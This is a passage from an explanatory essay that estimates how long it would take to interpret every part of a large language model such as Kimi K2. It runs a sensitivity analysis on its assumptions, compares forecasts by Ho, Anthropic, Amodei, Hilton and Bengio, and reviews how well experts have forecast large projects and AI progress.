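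A range 2.24 steps wide spans a factor of 10^2.24, or about 170. If the middle estimate were ten years, the 90% range would run from about nine months to 131 years. Two well-informed people could give answers near opposite ends of that range without either making an arithmetic mistake.

In practice the factors are correlated, because better AI speeds up the work and also helps companies build larger models. Kimi K3 has 5.4 times as many neurons as Kimi K2, so if the speed-up only doubled between the two, labelling the newer model would still take 2.7 times as long. For someone trying to understand whichever model is newest, these two changes partly cancel, so the answer is less uncertain. If the correlation between the number of parts and the speed-up were 0.5, for example, the combined range would narrow from 170-fold to 100-fold.

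Other correlations widen the range. A model with 5.4 times as many neurons has about 29 times as many pairs of neurons, so models with more parts tend to need a higher allowance. A correlation of 0.5 between the number of parts and the allowance would by itself widen the range from 170-fold to about 280-fold. Studying only Kimi K2 avoids both effects.

### Which assumption matters most

One way to compare the assumptions is to start from one set of values and change them one at a time. The starting values are five years to find a method, 47.3 million neurons, ten minutes per neuron, 150 people, an allowance of 24 and a speed-up of 340. They give a total of 6.9 years.

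| Value changed | Range tried | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a method | 1 to 50 years | 3 to 52 years, or never if there is no method |
| Parts | 28 million to 12.1 billion | 6 to 480 years |
| Time per part | 2 minutes to 1 hour | 5.4 to 16 years |
| Allowance for connections and checking | 1 to 23,000 | 5.1 to 1,800 years |
| Hours worked per year | 30,000 to 3 million | 5.2 to 24 years |
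| Speed-up from AI | 2 to 3,400 | 5.2 to 320 years |

The allowance for connections changes the finite answers most, because nobody knows how many connections matter. The time needed to find a method matters even more if researchers might never find one. The number of parts makes a large difference only if researchers have to use features rather than neurons, which they can count exactly.

Hiring ten times as many researchers would only shorten the total from 6.9 years to 5.2, because the formula fixes the search for a method at five years. A larger team might find the method sooner, but the formula doesn't account for that. If one pair of neurons in 1,000 matters, the job would take 1,800 years. Finding the method a few years sooner would then hardly affect the total, and a faster way to explain connections would save far more time.

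The range for the speed-up is wide because it is unclear whether explaining connections is routine work or needs judgement. If AI can only double the pace, the work takes centuries. Liu and colleagues found that extra rounds of revision soon stopped improving their descriptions, so a higher speed-up helps only if the faster work is good enough.

### What the published estimates need

Ho's forecast of figuring it all out in 2028 leaves about 25 months. Explaining the connections alone takes 1.9 years with the starting values, so researchers would have to find a method by about February 2027. With ten times as much computing power, explaining the connections would take about ten weeks, and researchers could search for a method until October 2028. In both cases, the forecast fails if as many as one pair in 1,000 matters.

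Anthropic's 2027 goal leaves thirteen months at most, so the company has to rely largely on existing methods. Amodei's bet on a reliable scan by 2030 to 2035 allows more time for research. Suppose a model contains 5 million circuits, in line with what Amodei expects. At the 2025 rate of 12 hours each, explaining them would take 60 million hours, or 200 years for 150 people. If those people had a suitable method by 2030, AI would have to make them 40 times as fast for them to finish by 2035.

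But a scan for faults might require explaining only some of those circuits. If 1% were enough, 150 people could explain them in two years without any speed-up, though they would first have to know which 1% to examine.

If Cammarata is right that neurons need no untangling, much of the time needed to find a method disappears. His jigsaw argument would also reduce the hours per part. If each doubling of the share explained cut the time per neuron by 20%, the 6.6 doublings from 1% to 100% would leave the last neurons taking 23% as long as those explained at the 1% mark. This saving would be substantial, but small compared with the thousandfold uncertainty about connections.

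Hilton gave no date, but he put the share of a model explained so far at less than 0.01%. If researchers had explained 0.01% in the six years since *Zoom In*, finishing at the same pace would take 60,000 years. The formula gives about the same answer with an allowance of 23,000 and a speed-up of 10. It matches Bengio's forecast if the time to find a method is infinite, whatever the other values are.

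### How accurate expert forecasts have been

Research on large projects is most relevant to jobs like labelling, where the method already exists. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner, reports that only 8.5% of some 16,000 projects finished both on time and within budget. The usual advice is to base an estimate on how long similar projects took, because an estimate built from parts, like the formula's, easily leaves out whatever nobody thought of.

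The Human Genome Project is a partly encouraging comparison for labelling. It began in 1990 with a 15-year plan and finished two years early, partly because sequencing machines became much faster. But it left out about 8% of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that its methods couldn't read. Scientists completed those stretches only in 2022, after the invention of machines that could read much longer pieces of DNA. If the last few per cent of Kimi K2's neurons also need a new method, they could take longer to label than all the others combined.

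Predictions about AI are a better guide to how well people forecast the discovery of a method, and these predictions have a poor record. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they were made, and experts' dates looked much like non-experts'.

Experts' answers also depend heavily on the wording. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and separately when machines could take over every occupation. The two achievements are very similar, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for the tasks and by 2116 for the occupations. This 69-year gap is a good reason to distrust dates for "understanding" a model unless the forecaster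 defines the word.

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated how fast AI would progress. In Sequoia Capital's interview with Ho, Roelof Botha recalled meeting Stanford's self-driving car team 20 years earlier. Driverless cars did reach San Francisco, but perhaps a few years later than the visionaries had expected. In 2021, forecasters recruited for a project by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt underestimated progress in mathematics. They predicted that the best model would score 12.7% on a test of competition problems by mid-2022, but the actual score was 50.3%.

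People also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, asked finance executives for ranges they were 80% sure would contain the stock market's return. The ranges contained it only 36% of the time. If the five tenfold ranges were also too narrow and should each have been hundredfold, the combined range would be about 30,000-fold instead of 170-fold.
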